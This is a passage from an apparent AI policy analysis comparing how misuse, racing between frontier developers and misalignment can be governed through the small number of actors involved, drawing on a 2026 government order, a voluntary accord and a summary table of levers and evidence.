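Of the three risks, racing best fits the argument that AI is easier to govern because few actors are involved. Those who cause the problem are also the ones who must agree, and they can reduce it without first solving any scientific question. Even partial agreement helps, because if two of the three leading companies slow down, the third has less reason to hurry. By contrast, a single public copy of a dangerous model can undo every restriction on the others. The relevant computing clusters are large, so each party has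 some chance of seeing whether the others have kept the agreement. Less racing also helps with misalignment, because companies that are not racing can more easily stop when an inspector finds something wrong.

Someone who judges by what governments will actually do could instead reasonably conclude from the record of 2026 that concentrated control is most useful against misuse, where officials fear an obvious enemy and do not have to restrain their own side. That summer, the American government's only binding order to a frontier developer over a particular model concerned misuse, and it worked the same evening. On racing, the government obtained a voluntary accord and talks with China.

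That argument is good for the next few months but less convincing for longer periods, because the government's power over Anthropic will be of little use against an open model that can do what Mythos does. Racing is the reverse case. The companies that matter will remain few for as long as frontier training needs enormous clusters, but they and their governments have yet to accept a limit. People who regard misalignment as speculative will see less reason to ask for a limit, and will prefer to put the effort into defences that many people can use.

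| Risk | Who must comply | Lever | How long it lasts | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Companies with closed models that have the dangerous capability, then anyone who holds comparable open weights | Refusing requests, vetting customers, government orders | Until a comparable open model appears, recently within about three to seven months | One order cut off two models within hours; Anthropic says other models could do the same things |
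| Racing | Three developers for about six months; at least nine, and two governments, for longer | Mutual limits on training, backed by control of chips and inspection of large clusters | As long as each party believes that the others are complying | Companies paused separately for weeks; the accord is voluntary and the US–China guardrails have no published content |
| Misalignment | Every developer able to train a dangerous system | Inspectors inside companies, and a decision to stop | Until somebody trains such a system or researchers find a reliable way to make one safe | Outsiders have investigated accidents afterwards; no accepted test shows that a system is safe |
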